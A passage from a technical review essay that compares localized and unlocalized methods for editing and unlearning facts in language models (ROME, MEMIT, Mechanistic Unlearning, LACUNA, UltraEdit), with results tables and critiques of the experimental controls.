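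Editing a fact where it is located doesn't guarantee its removal either. The same paper describes earlier work by Patil and colleagues (2023), who used ROME and MEMIT to delete facts but could still recover them from hidden states and through rephrased questions. The TOFU study can't show whether location helps, because ROME, IKE and WISE differ in far more than where they make the edit.

### Training the layers that look up a fact

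Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, ran a better-controlled test. They divided recall into two stages. In fact lookup, early MLPs add information about the subject to its hidden state. In extraction, later components select the relevant information and turn it into an answer. They suspected that causal tracing favours extraction components because it measures effects on the final answer. An edit there could leave the fact in the hidden state, and the model might still use it to answer a different kind of question.

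Their main dataset links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden state at each layer. They chose the MLPs in the layers where the probe's accuracy rose fastest, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

CounterFact has too many different answers for such a probe, so they first found the components that directly affect the answer, then chose the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

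All versions of the editor used gradient training with the same kinds of loss, covering the edited facts, the facts to keep and ordinary text. They differed in which weights could change. The lookup, causal-tracing and random versions trained the same number of weights. In one test, the model had to forget that every basketball player in the dataset plays basketball. The table shows the results in percent.

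| Weights trained | Old answer, original prompt | Old answer, multiple choice | Other facts kept | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole network | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Training the weights chosen by causal tracing produced a model that rarely gave the old answer to the original prompt but nearly always chose it in a multiple-choice question. Training the lookup MLPs worked much better, and also beat training the whole network by about 9 points on multiple choice and 2 on MMLU.

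Guo and colleagues then tested whether retraining could restore the original facts. They edited the model to give 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, retrained it on the correct sports of half of them, and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits located by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so the 20% figure suggests that the edits were still affecting the model's answers.

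The 63% and 20% versions both used a location, so the contrast between them does not compare located with unlocated editing. In their appendix, Guo and colleagues describe the results from the whole network, all MLPs, random MLPs and random components as "competitive" with those from the lookup MLPs. For removal, then, a like-for-like comparison shows a large advantage for lookup layers over causal tracing but only a small one over no localization.

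The other retraining tests don't distinguish the methods. When the edit had changed every player of one sport to golf, retraining on half of them restored the correct answer for all the others, regardless of which weights had been edited. A model would be expected to do this after learning the general pattern. On CounterFact, no version recovered more than 7%, so the retraining was too weak to reveal a difference.

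Probes gave further support. After edits located by causal tracing, probes could still detect the old sport in early layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. This is partly inevitable, though, because an edit to a late layer can't change earlier hidden states.

Causal tracing's poor results are also only weak evidence against ROME and MEMIT. In Gemma-7B, Guo and colleagues' version of tracing mostly picked later MLPs, unlike the averaged traces that led Meng and colleagues to the early and middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the lookup layers (2 to 8) include layers 4 to 8, which locate-then-edit methods often use. The test may therefore favour the region that ROME and MEMIT edit, even though it counts against one way of finding that region.

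### Planting facts in known weights

*LACUNA*, from July 2026, tests the idea behind that experiment in a different way, using facts whose location is known. Boglioni and colleagues planted personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the available weights. Training text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight.

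The unlearning methods then had to remove details belonging to three groups and keep those of the other three. To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how strongly the method had changed it. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forgotten groups scores higher than one from elsewhere. For example, if two weights from the forgotten groups score 9 and 4, and two from elsewhere score 5 and 1, the weight from the forgotten groups scores higher in three of the four pairings. Precision is therefore 0.75, whereas random changes would give 0.5.

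For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a gradient method with no localization step, had a precision of only 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which restrict their changes to selected components, did no better. OracleGrad, which received the true location, reached 0.915. After unlearning, 1.6% of answer tokens still matched the forgotten addresses with OracleGrad, compared with 17.7% for SimNPO, 36.8% for MemFlex and 63.2% for AlphaEdit.

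Boglioni and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times about each forgotten person. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone and driver's license numbers.

This is encouraging for localization, but OracleGrad and SimNPO also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. Running OracleGrad's loss on an equally large random set of weights would be a fairer test.

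The results are even less informative about causal tracing. The planted facts are spread evenly over all but the last two layers, so there is no single correct layer to find, and AlphaEdit was almost certain to have low precision. Boglioni and colleagues also used AlphaEdit's usual early and middle layers without running causal tracing. They acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally.

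They also cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that success at unlearning didn't depend on training the weights that localization methods select. Together with *LACUNA*, this finding suggests that knowing the true location could help, but current methods may not find it.

### Edits that wear off in some prompts

An edited model can also return to its old answer without retraining. In an example from *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), LLaMA3-8B correctly names Donald Trump as president after an edit, but goes back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the same prompt. Xie, Cao and colleagues call this superficial editing.

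They tested three kinds of text placed before the prompt: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. They included Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning method. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edited LLaMA3-8B returned to the old answer, with the three kinds of text in the order listed above.

| Editor | CounterFact | ZsRE |
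|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49 / 31 / 29 | 68 / 89 / 70 |
| ROME | 55 / 62 / 38 | 34 / 33 / 53 |
| MEMIT | 53 / 40 / 37 | 44 / 46 / 28 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 / 68 / 35 | 44 / 61 / 46 |

Fine-tuning did better than the located editors on CounterFact and worse on ZsRE, but both results have caveats. On CounterFact, its specificity was 34% to 52%, compared with 83% to 85% for ROME. On ZsRE, it reached only about 75% edit success, so some of the old answers may come from edits that never worked.

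These figures also overstate how often edited models return to their old answers in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already caused this in a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. They did not use fine-tuning or AlphaEdit to select the prompts, which should have made the test easier for those two methods.

Located and unlocated weight edits were therefore tested on the same prompts, but they also differed in their update formulas and how well they worked before the attack. The experiment didn't include newer fine-tuning methods such as LocFT-BF, or any editor that uses a prompt or an external memory. A more informative test would train different layers with the same loss, as Guo and colleagues did, and match the resulting versions on edit success and specificity before attacking them.

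Xie and colleagues used localization to explain the failure. They compared hidden states with and without the added text and found that the text weakened the new fact at the subject's last token in early layers. In later layers, certain attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) brought the old answer to the end of the prompt. Switching off the most active of these heads in a ROME-edited LLaMA3-8B lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer's probability rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so the heads explain part of the problem.

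It is less clear that the heads retrieve a stored fact. All three kinds of added text mention the old answer, so the heads may instead copy it from the prompt. Repeating an unrelated name before the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model answered with that name, copying would be the more likely explanation.

### Does an editor need to find the subject?

ROME and MEMIT locate a token as well as a range of layers, and the evidence for their choice of token is stronger. The *BetaEdit* test and Park and Jo's experiments with diffusion models both changed the token while keeping the same type of editor, and both favoured the last subject token. They show that ROME-style editors need a good subject key, but other editors may not.

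Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, present an editor that never identifies the subject. For each edit, it runs the model once forwards and once backwards. It records the hidden state $h$ at the position of the answer and the gradient $g$, which indicates how the layer's output should change to make the answer more likely. It then rescales both using running averages from all the edits so far, giving $\tilde h$ and $\tilde g$, and sets the desired change to

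$$v=-\eta\,\|\tilde h\|^2\,\tilde g,$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the edit. With the hidden states of a batch in the rows of $H$ and the desired changes in the rows of $V$, the weight update is

$$\Delta=(H^TH+I)^{-1}H^TV.$$

For a single edit with $h=(2,1)$ and a desired change of 1, the update is (2, 1) divided by 6. It raises the output for $h$ by 5/6 and leaves the output for (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to $h$, unchanged. The formula closely resembles MEMIT's, but it uses the identity matrix $I$ where MEMIT uses statistics on preserved keys.

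Gu and colleagues argue that the rescaling makes those statistics unnecessary because it turns them into roughly an identity matrix. That is doubtful, since rescaling each entry separately doesn't remove the correlations between entries. But the rescaling clearly matters in practice, because without it, average edit success after 20,000 ZsRE edits fell from 84.5% to 36.2%.

Whether UltraEdit beats a subject-based editor depends on the scoring method. The table shows results, in percent, for ZsRE edits in LLaMA-3-8B. The first score is based on whether the edited model's top choices match the right answer, and the second on a language model's judgment of the edited model's written answers.

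| Editor and scoring | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit, top choices | 90.1 | 87.4 | 49.5 |
| AlphaEdit, top choices | 74.3 | 67.9 | 22.9 |
| UltraEdit, judged answers | 52.9 | 49.8 | 40.1 |
| AlphaEdit, judged answers | 58.5 | 56.4 | 24.6 |

AlphaEdit produced more correct answers to the edited questions, while UltraEdit better preserved answers to unrelated questions. In Mistral-7B, however, AlphaEdit scored zero on every measure, while the model edited with UltraEdit answered 24.5% of the edited questions correctly, as scored by the judge. In LLaMA-3-8B, UltraEdit handled two million edits from Gu and colleagues' own dataset, with 83.5% edit success measured by top choices.

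An editor can therefore work on a very large scale without finding the subject, but UltraEdit still depends on preset layers. On ZsRE, these are layers 18 to 26 in GPT-J and layers 29 and 30 in Mistral. In LLaMA, they vary by dataset. UltraEdit also differs from AlphaEdit in its layers, token and update formula, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of ignoring the subject.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that when an edit ignores the subject, gradients can concentrate on punctuation, the last token, or a word that only happens to accompany the right answer. The edit may then attach to the wrong part of the input. Anchoring the edit to the subject avoids this, provided the subject's start and end can be identified. Running UltraEdit with the subject's hidden state in place of the answer's, with everything else unchanged, would measure how much anchoring helps.
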